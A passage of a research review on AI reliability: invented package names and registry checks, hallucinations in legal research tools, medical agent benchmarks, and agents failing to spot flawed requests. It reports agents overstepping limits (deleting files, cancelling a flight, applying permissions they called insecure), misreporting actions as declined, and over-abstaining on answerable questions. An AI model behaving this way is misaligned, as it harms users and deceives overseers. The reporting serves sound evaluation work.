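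Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each, without tools. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The questions came from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the newer test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models seem to have caught up with commercial ones. But the lowest rate in the newer test, 3.63%, was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, the lowest in the earlier study.

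All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Invented references tend to vary from model to model. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of titles cited by only one model matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of titles cited by three or more. Asking several models is therefore a useful test of whether a paper exists, but it would miss the package names that they all invent.

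### Checking names against the registry

A package registry has a complete list of its packages, so a program can determine whether a name exists with a single query. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this list to check names as the model writes them. No equally complete list exists for academic papers or web pages.

PackMonitor detects when a language model is writing an installation command. Once the model starts a package name, PackMonitor blocks any token (a short piece of text) that could not lead to one of the 706,618 names on its copy of the PyPI list. It lets the name end only when it matches a listed name in full. This is the strictest form of gate, because the model cannot write an unlisted name in such a command.

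Liu and colleagues compared PackMonitor with a self-check and with retrieval, which here adds valid package names to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of recommended packages that did not exist.

| Model | No check | Retrieval | Self-check | PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39 | 5.77 | 7.55 | 0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27 | 5.94 | 3.98 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 0 |
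| Llama 3 8B | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.93 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71 | 5.15 | 4.22 | 0 |

Retrieval and self-checks each left most invented names in place for most models. A model shown some valid names can still invent others. PackMonitor made each answer take 7% to 28% longer.

The zeros follow from the design, so they would hold for larger models too, as long as the list is accurate and the name appears in a command that the software recognizes. The model can still recommend the wrong package, because once it begins to write an invented name, it has to finish with some registered name, which could belong to an unrelated project. Liu and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on a standard set of short programming exercises, but those exercises do not test whether the model picks suitable packages. The method also needs control over how the model chooses tokens, which companies that sell access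 to closed models don't generally give their customers. Those customers can still check the finished answer against the registry.

### False alarms

A check that looks up every imported name in a package registry can mistake real packages for invented ones and reject correct code, because many Python packages are installed under one name and imported under another. For example, programmers install the image library Pillow but write "import PIL".

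Earlier versions of Churilov's paper made this mistake and also relied on an outdated list of packages. Correcting the method lowered every model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth. Of the 1,394 names originally counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 were correct import names and another 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, had the same problem with a coding agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. Their agent looks up each package name, retries if one is bad, and eventually passes the task to a larger model. In the first version, the small model used up its attempts on 79% of prompts, partly because the software mistook ordinary words such as "python" for package names. Extracting names more accurately and adding a table of 24 import names reduced this to about 30%, on a somewhat different set of prompts.

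The results also show that detecting a bad package name is easier than replacing it. In the final test of 300 prompts, about a third of which were designed to provoke an invented name, 62% of first attempts passed. Retries and the larger model raised this only to 76%. The retries made the model's choices more random, which does little to help if the model has not learned the right name. For the remaining prompts, the agent could only warn the user not to install the package.

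### Registered names that are still wrong

About half of the 179 names that Raj and Sahu's agent flagged were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have passed them. The agent caught them with a classifier, a small statistical model that relies mostly on how many people maintain a package and whether it links to a public code page. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squatters or poor imitations of well-known projects.

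That probably overstates the danger. At least 54 of the roughly 90 flags were for names such as "pil", "faiss" and "skimage", which are the correct import names for well-known packages. Installing a package called "pil" could be a mistake, but importing PIL after installing Pillow is normal. The software collected names from both kinds of command, so some of these flags were probably false alarms. A better check would treat installation and import commands separately and apply the strictest rules to installation.

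Attackers sometimes register the names that models invent, though so far this seems rare. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of the 25 carried malware. An existence check at that point would still have blocked about 99% of the invented names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past, and an existence check would have approved those packages while they were online.

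*Importing Phantoms (2025)* proposes comparing each name with a list of the packages that existed before the model's training data ended. The model cannot have learned about a package that appeared later, so a name missing from the list is suspicious even if the package now exists. This check would catch an attacker who registers an invented name after the model's release, but not malware that was already in the registry at the training cutoff. It could also reject a legitimate new package that an agent found through search, so an agent with web access would need a way to approve exceptions.

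## What has been measured in law and medicine?

In law, searching for sources before answering greatly improves accuracy, but systems that search still make serious mistakes. In a difficult test from 2026, the best agent answered 42.9% of legal research questions fully correctly with search tools and 8.7% without them. Tests of agents in medicine show less about the effect of looking up information, because those that use patient records generally don't include a version without access to the records. They do show that agents with access often fail to complete their tasks. In the most realistic test, the best agent completed 46% of its tasks, and only a tenth of the checks it failed concerned finding information.

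### The Stanford study of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024 they launched AI tools that search the companies' databases before answering. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools in spring 2024 and compared them with GPT-4 answering without searching a database.

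The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools, so it could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 were about law that differs between courts or has changed. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise.

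An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave correct information without citing any authority. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

The table gives the results in percent. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

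| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it answered so few questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

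All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, partly because they left more questions unanswered. When Magesh and colleagues looked only at questions that a tool had answered, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. GPT-4 was also instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its error rate. The results for Lexis+ AI are better evidence that lookup helps, since it hallucinated significantly less often than the other two legal tools even when only answered questions were counted.

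Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court held. In another answer it presented a defendant's statement as the court's view. It also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and drops any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the overruled rule stays in the answer without the citation that could alert a reader to the error.

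### The vendors' objections

Stanford's study originally covered only Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI. Lerner of Law360 Pulse reported that Thomson Reuters complained the study had tested the wrong product, and that the researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the right one. Thomson Reuters then gave them access to its main Westlaw tool. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that this tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of the LexisNexis product.

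Thomson Reuters next argued that the study included types of question that its customers rarely or never ask. In its own tests, on hundreds of questions that lawyers graded, the tool was about 90% accurate. The objection is a fair reason not to treat 33% as the error rate in everyday use, and Magesh and colleagues, who chose hard questions on purpose, do not claim that it is. But hallucination rates were also high for general research questions, including those from the bar exam, so unusual questions cannot explain the whole gap. The company did not include its test questions or define accuracy in its post, so the 90% figure is hard to assess.

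LexisNexis relied on a narrower meaning of hallucination. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it said that it promises real linked citations, not perfect answers. This promise covers reference failures but not support failures, in which the linked case is real but does not support the claim. Support failures take a lawyer much longer to find.

### Newer legal tests

The Stanford rates describe products from early 2024. The main independent comparison since then, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with web search on 200 research questions, most of them from large law firms. The two big vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not opt in, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), and a third vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. Vendors that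 expect poor results have a reason to stay out, so the scores may be better than those of the market as a whole.

On the questions they answered, the legal products averaged 80% accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. On a combined scale, the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. Every AI product could search, so the test compares kinds of lookup and does not measure how much lookup improves the answers.

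In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions that practicing attorneys wrote based on invented situations. Each model answered once from memory and once as an agent that could search the web and a database of court opinions and read the results. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every requirement on a list averaging 9.4 items and its links led to the authorities it named.

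Another model graded the answers. Its grades for whole answers matched the majority of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, about as often as the attorneys agreed with one another. The table gives results in percent for four of the models and the average for all 13.

| Model | Fully correct, no tools | Fully correct, tools | Partial credit, no tools | Partial credit, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7 | 42.9 | 63.0 | 85.4 |
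| GPT-5.5 | 6.8 | 40.0 | 57.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.5 | 20.8 | 60.8 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2 | 12.6 | 42.6 | 68.0 |
| Average of 13 models | 4.7 | 27.2 | 53.2 | 78.8 |

The weakest model with tools beat the strongest model without them. Some of the gap comes from the link requirement, since models without tools have to write web addresses from memory. Models with tools could also work for up to three hours, while those without had to answer in one step. But the large rise in partial credit suggests that the tools improved the legal content of the answers too.

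Invented citations made up a minority of the remaining failures. The agents missed at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions. In a further 4.3% of runs, the answer met every requirement but had a bad link or one that led to the wrong authority. That is about one in seven of the answers that met every requirement, so a lawyer would still need to open the links in a good answer.

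### A randomized trial with law students

Benchmarks grade what a tool writes, but a lawyer may correct a false answer before it reaches a client or a court. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared the work people did with Vincent AI (a vLex product that retrieves legal sources), with o1-preview (an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024), and without AI.

The participants, 127 law students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota, completed six tasks, including writing an email to a client, drafting a contract or memo, and analyzing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Law Quadrangle, Michigan's law school magazine, 2025). The tools were randomly assigned to tasks.

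Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130%. Work done with Vincent did not contain more hallucinations than work done without AI, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. Its design gives about 254 pieces of work per condition. If 1% of the work done without AI contained a fabrication, that would be two or three pieces, and even a doubling of the rate could easily be due to chance.

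Unlike a survey of lawyers, the trial assigned the tools at random, so its results can't be explained by more careful people choosing one tool or saving it for easy tasks. The results also reflect any checking the students did themselves, which a benchmark leaves out. But Vincent and o1-preview differ in more than retrieval, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of retrieval. Practicing lawyers may also check their work differently from students.

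### Retrieval for clinical questions

The clearest comparison on medical questions is still HalluHard, in which search cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate by about two thirds. Many clinical studies have tested retrieval, but their methods vary so much that their results are hard to combine. Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed the field in *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* because it had no overview of the available datasets, methods and ways of evaluating results. A newer review, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, covers work up to May 2026. It includes systems that combine retrieval with fine-tuning (further training of the model), so their gains cannot be credited to retrieval alone.

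Individual studies often don't compare the same model with and without retrieval, which is needed to isolate the effect of a lookup. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, tested four models with retrieval on two German guidelines about diseases of the blood vessels that supply the brain. GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, was the only one they also tested without retrieval.

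*Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models' Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) measured the completeness of answers rather than their errors. The study compared eight commercial tools on twelve questions. ChatGPT listed the medical concepts that appeared in the tools' answers, and the team sorted them into "must-have" and "nice-to-have". Because the list came from the tools' own answers, the method could not detect a concept that all eight left out. A tool could also include every essential concept and still get a dose wrong.

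### Agents that read patient records

An agent working in a hospital would have to find the relevant facts in a patient's record, interpret them and then place an order. Several benchmarks test parts of this using FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records.

*FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests only reading, with 2,931 questions about patients. It reports how much of the necessary data each agent found and how often the agent answered correctly. The results below are for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

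| Method | Share of needed records found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One retrieval step | 58% | 22% |
| One retrieval step, then code to process the data | 58% | 33% |
| Several retrieval steps | 71% | 20% |

Searching repeatedly found more of the right records but produced slightly fewer correct answers. It also retrieved more irrelevant records, which may have confused the model. Letting the model write code to process the records helped much more, even though it retrieved no additional records. Part of the difficulty is that agents often misread the records' format, even after retrieving everything they needed.

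*MedAgentBench*, which also includes orders, has 300 tasks that physicians wrote based on the de-identified records of 100 patients. But *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that only three of the tasks call for a medication order, and that the server acknowledges orders without saving them. A high score therefore provides very little information about prescribing errors. To study such errors, the paper adds 15 tasks in which a patient needs magnesium or potassium.

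*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test so far. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice. The agent reads the patient's record, decides what to do, places orders and writes a note. For example, it might calculate a stroke-risk score from a patient's age and diagnoses before deciding on a blood thinner. Software checks the orders the agent actually created, and a model helps grade the reasoning and notes. Physicians reviewed every task.

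GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task three times in a row was 28.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7% and 18.0%. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed 89% of them would complete about 46% of tasks, so an agent could have a low score and still pass most checkpoints.

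Averaged over the 12 models, half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, and only 12.4% concerned finding data. Orders and documentation each made up just under a fifth. These shares also depend on how many checkpoints of each kind the benchmark contains. Still, a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 supports the same pattern. Both models rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

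Reading more of the record seems to have helped GPT-5.5 report it more faithfully than Opus 4.6 did. GPT-5.5 made 41.9 tool calls per task, compared with 25.2 for Opus 4.6. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient was not taking a common type of stomach-acid drug when the record listed one. But more lookups don't guarantee good results. Kimi K2.6 made 42.4 calls per task and completed only 17.0% of tasks.

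None of these figures measures harm to patients. Liu and colleagues sort failures by the kind of step that went wrong, not by how badly a patient might suffer. An incomplete sentence in a note can fail a task just as a wrong prescription can. When agents failed at placing orders, they had usually described the right action in the note but never created the order, which could delay a treatment or test if nobody noticed. A missing safety warning might be harmless for one patient and serious for another. A useful measure of harm would need physicians to rate the likely consequences of each error, and would need to count missed treatment separately from wrong treatment.

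### Why the benefit differs

A lookup helps only if it finds the right document. Ask Practical Law AI left many questions unanswered, mainly because its library of about 90,000 practice guides and similar material does not include court decisions or statutes. Westlaw has larger databases but still had a high hallucination rate, so a complete database mostly removes one cause of failure, and others remain.

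The search method also affects reliability, and the better method depends on the model and the documents. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* combined two search methods with four models and tested all eight systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code in French. With GPT-5, 20.1% of answers about data protection contained an unsupported or contradicted claim when the system used keyword search, compared with 36.2% when it used a search that matches texts by meaning. With Mixtral, an older open model, the rates on the civil code were 41.1% for keyword search and 13.7% for search by meaning.

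The study's separate figures for contradicted claims, the more serious of the two kinds, are unreliable. For several systems, it reports more answers with contradicted claims than answers with claims of either kind, which is impossible if both counts cover the same claims.

Patient records cause a different problem, because a search may miss information even when the record is complete. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) notes that a single badly formed search term can return an empty result without an error message. A failed search for allergies would then look the same to the agent as a patient having no allergies. If the agent goes on to prescribe a drug, it can harm the patient despite having checked.

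When no single document states the answer, the model must still combine the sources it finds. In *Legal Research Bench*, agents fully answered 20.4% of questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, compared with 29.9% of other questions. Drozdov and colleagues found this gap for every model, and it remained after they adjusted for the number of requirements and sources. In the Stanford study, the causes of error differed by product. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. A better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

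Changes in the law make retrieval harder because an old decision stays in the database after a court overrules it. Ask Practical Law AI answered a question about abortion with a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, even though the title of one article it cited mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. A restricted database can also be out of date. In the test by Vals AI, ChatGPT's sources were better than those of the legal products only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because ChatGPT searched the open web. The 2026 agents seem to handle outdated law better. In *Legal Research Bench*, they fully answered 28.7% of questions that turned on whether a rule was still valid, slightly above their overall average.

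The damage from a wrong answer depends on who reviews it. Thomson Reuters tells lawyers to use its tool to speed up their research, not to replace it, and says the references make most errors quick to find. Magesh and colleagues are less optimistic, because checking every claim by hand takes up much of the time the tool saves. Westlaw's users also had more to check, since its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

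Court records show that some lawyers skip this step. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker covers general chatbots as well as legal tools, and use of both has grown, so the rising count does not mean the tools are getting worse. California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

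In the consultations that *PhysicianBench* is based on, the specialist only gives advice, and the patient's own doctor decides whether to follow it. The agents in the test place orders themselves, so their scores do not reflect this safeguard. A doctor who read the agent's note would probably notice a missing dose. A false statement about which drugs the patient takes would be harder to catch, because the doctor would have to check the record.

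## Do agents notice when the request itself is wrong or incomplete?

Agents often miss faults in the requests they receive. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks, one sound and one with a single flaw. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Agents could fix many flawed requests by asking the user a question, but they ask too rarely and often about the wrong thing.

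### Four kinds of faulty request

Input validation means testing a request before acting on it. Some requests rest on a false premise. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a program stops because it cannot find a package, and the user assumes the package isn't installed. It is installed, but in a different Python environment from the one the program is using. The agent should correct the user and switch environments.

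Other requests name something that does not exist. In one task from *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), the user wants to forward an announcement to a nonexistent email address. The agent should say so and ask for the right one.

A request can also lack a necessary detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight, so the agent should ask for it.

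Some requests are impossible. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) told agents to set aside 20,000 GB as extra memory on a 54 GB disk. The agent should abstain and explain why.

### Questions without an answer

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on opinion, lack necessary facts or leave the user's intention unclear. For some of the math and science questions, the researchers deleted everything before the final sentence, so the model might be asked for a total without being given the numbers.

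A response counted as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. A small model classified the responses and matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which the model being tested abstained.

Across the 20 models, abstention scores ranged from near perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a set of medical ones. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

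Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the drop extended to math and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. When one of them was allowed to reason at greater length, it answered more questions correctly but did not get better at abstaining, and it got worse on one dataset.

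The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards definite answers a program can mark as correct. In Tülu 3, an open model with a published copy from each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards. A prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without significantly increasing needless abstention.

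Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern has persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested six model families and found that reasoning training widened the gap between how well models answer and how well they abstain.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of the newest models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer among the options and then with it replaced by a wrong one. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0.0% of questions for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Gemini models at about 6% and the Claude models at 36% to 49%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

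A model can abstain often without being able to tell good questions from bad ones. Astra abstained on about 74% of questions with no right option, but also on 63% of those with one. Some of the abstentions in the second group were reasonable, since a model that doesn't know the subject can't tell which option is right.

### Invented items and obscure real ones

Models seem to be better at recognizing things that do not exist. Besides their main benchmark, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions to see when models abstain and when they make things up. Two hundred were about artworks and research papers. Half of these works were invented and half were real but obscure, such as pieces by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The questions were worded the same way for both. The other 150 questions covered invented or extremely obscure facts in geography,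 history and science.

Models abstained more often on the invented artworks and papers than on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training data, so the model can detect that it is unfamiliar. An obscure painting may appear in a few documents, which is enough to prompt a guess but too little to make the guess reliable.

This is consistent with the high rates of invented references in tests where models had to supply references themselves, because noticing that a given title is unfamiliar is a different task from recalling real titles. But an agent that searches only when the model signals doubt would skip many searches on obscure subjects.

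GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without, particularly on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models abstained less. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective reasoning helps a model detect gaps in its knowledge. This explanation fits the results on their main benchmark, where reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its non-reasoning one (76.8% against 75.8%).

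The type of task probably matters too. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 image-instruction pairs to test whether models decline instructions that a robot should not follow. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more reasoning lowered the rate for GPT-5.4. Reasoning may expose gaps in a model's knowledge when it is asked about an unknown painting, but when it is told to act, it may use the reasoning to work out how to comply.

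### Agents that press on

Shayegani and colleagues call this second tendency blind goal-directedness, meaning that an agent pursues the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They tested nine models on 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, with 30 tasks for each of three patterns:

- **Harmful in context.** The agent has to copy the contents of a text file into a comment on someone's post, and the file turns out to contain a death threat.
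- **Ambiguous.** The user asks the agent to run "the script" that tidies a folder, but there are two. Agents often chose one by its name without opening it, and it deleted all the files.
- **Contradictory or impossible.** The user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

A language model judged whether each agent pursued the flawed goal and whether it succeeded. Its verdicts matched human verdicts 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. The table gives averages for the nine models, in percent.

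| Type of task | Pursued the flawed goal | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | 81.1 | 52.5 |
| Ambiguous | 74.0 | 42.6 |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87.4 | 28.9 |
| All | 80.8 | 41.3 |

Agents carried out fewer of the contradictory or impossible tasks largely because nearly half of those tasks cannot be done. Claude Opus 4 pursued the flawed goal least often (63.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 most often (95.5%).

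The researchers then tried two prompts. One told the agent to consider safety, feasibility and context, and the other also told it to pause and reflect before each step. The reflective prompt cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%, but most other models improved less. Some agents identified the problem and carried on anyway. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, recommended safer ones, and then applied the insecure ones.

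The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behavior, so the 80.8% figure is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary work. Every task also contained a fault, so the experiment did not test whether the prompts make agents refuse good requests.

### Telling sound requests from flawed ones

AgentAbstain avoids the second problem by pairing each flawed task with a sound one that is otherwise identical. For example, an agent might have to summarize the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the flawed version, the file is labeled 2024 but the official registry lists the 2025 draft as approved. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero on the 263 pairs, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%.

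Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both the sound and the flawed version of a task correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the 17 models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but 59.1% of the flawed ones. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better than older ones at stopping when a task was flawed, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more sound tasks but stopped less reliably.

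Agents got 67% of pairs right when the flaw was a missing tool, but only 28% when two sources disagreed. Some flaws came to light only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these, the agent had already received the tool result that revealed the problem, so reading more would not have prevented those failures.

Agents were no more careful when a task would change something. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved a write action and 61.8% of those that only called for information. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the flawed runs, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had declined.

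### How much do clarifying questions help?

When the user has the missing information, asking for it can help a lot. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 real bug reports, removing details such as error messages. Agents worked from the full report, from the short version alone, or from the short version with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking questions raised the rate of fixed bugs by up to 74% compared with the short version alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B fixed 54% as many. The simulated user could also tell agents which files to change, so part of the gain may come from information that the full report lacked.

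Those agents had to ask, but in a second experiment each agent received either a full or a short report and decided whether to ask. A neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, and a stronger one described asking as critical to success. The table shows the percentage of full reports that agents asked about (needless) and the percentage of short reports that they did not ask about (missed).

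| Model | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, strong prompt | Missed, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Stronger encouragement helped Sonnet 4 on both measures. It made Sonnet 3.5 and Llama ask questions more often, whether or not they needed to. Qwen never asked any.

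Newer models still have this problem. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each coding or database task. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about those details. Chen and colleagues made similar changes to tasks in everyday apps such as email and shopping. The table gives success rates in percent.

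| Test | Model | No answers | Can ask | Told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday apps (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 12.8 | 41.8 | 78.1 |
| Databases (Trinh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or less | 39.3 | 90.7 |
| Databases (Trinh and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 5 or less | 17.3 | 86.0 |
| Coding (Trinh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or less | 9.4 | 69.1 |
| Coding (Trinh and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 5 or less | 1.3 | 67.3 |

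The two tests' rates are not comparable, because Trinh and colleagues gave each agent three attempts. The 41.8% for GPT-5.5 also reflects a slightly stricter criterion than the figures beside it, since the agent had to ask every necessary question as well as complete the task. But in every row, letting the agent ask questions recovered only part of its performance with full information.

An agent fails a HiL-Bench task if it leaves even one gap unresolved. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the coding tasks. Of the questions it asked, 54% addressed a real gap in the database tasks and only 26% did in the coding tasks.

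Agents also need to explore before they know what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus see only the written description of the database tasks, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent required to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 learned about as much from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

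Agents ask more questions when their software makes it easy or their training encourages it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that the same OpenAI model asked questions three times as often in OpenAI's coding program as in another one, possibly because OpenAI's program has a dedicated tool for questions. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly judged whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear.

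The benefit of asking may be smaller when the missing detail is a limit on what the agent is allowed to do, such as which data it may open. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked about unclear limits. It estimated that asking would bring only limited gains in compliance, and it advises users to state such limits before handing over the task.

### When the user is mistaken too

The simulated users in these experiments had correct information, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than a real person. The measured gains are therefore probably higher than an agent would achieve with real users who misremember or guess.

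A mistaken user is more likely to notice the error if the agent reports what it found. In the task with the nonexistent email address, the simulated user supplies the right address when told that the first one does not exist. If the agent only asked where to send the message, a real user might repeat the mistake. In another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the user's brother sends a shopping list and money to pay for it, but the amount doesn't match the total price. When the agent points this out, the user checks with the brother and learns that he left an item off the list.

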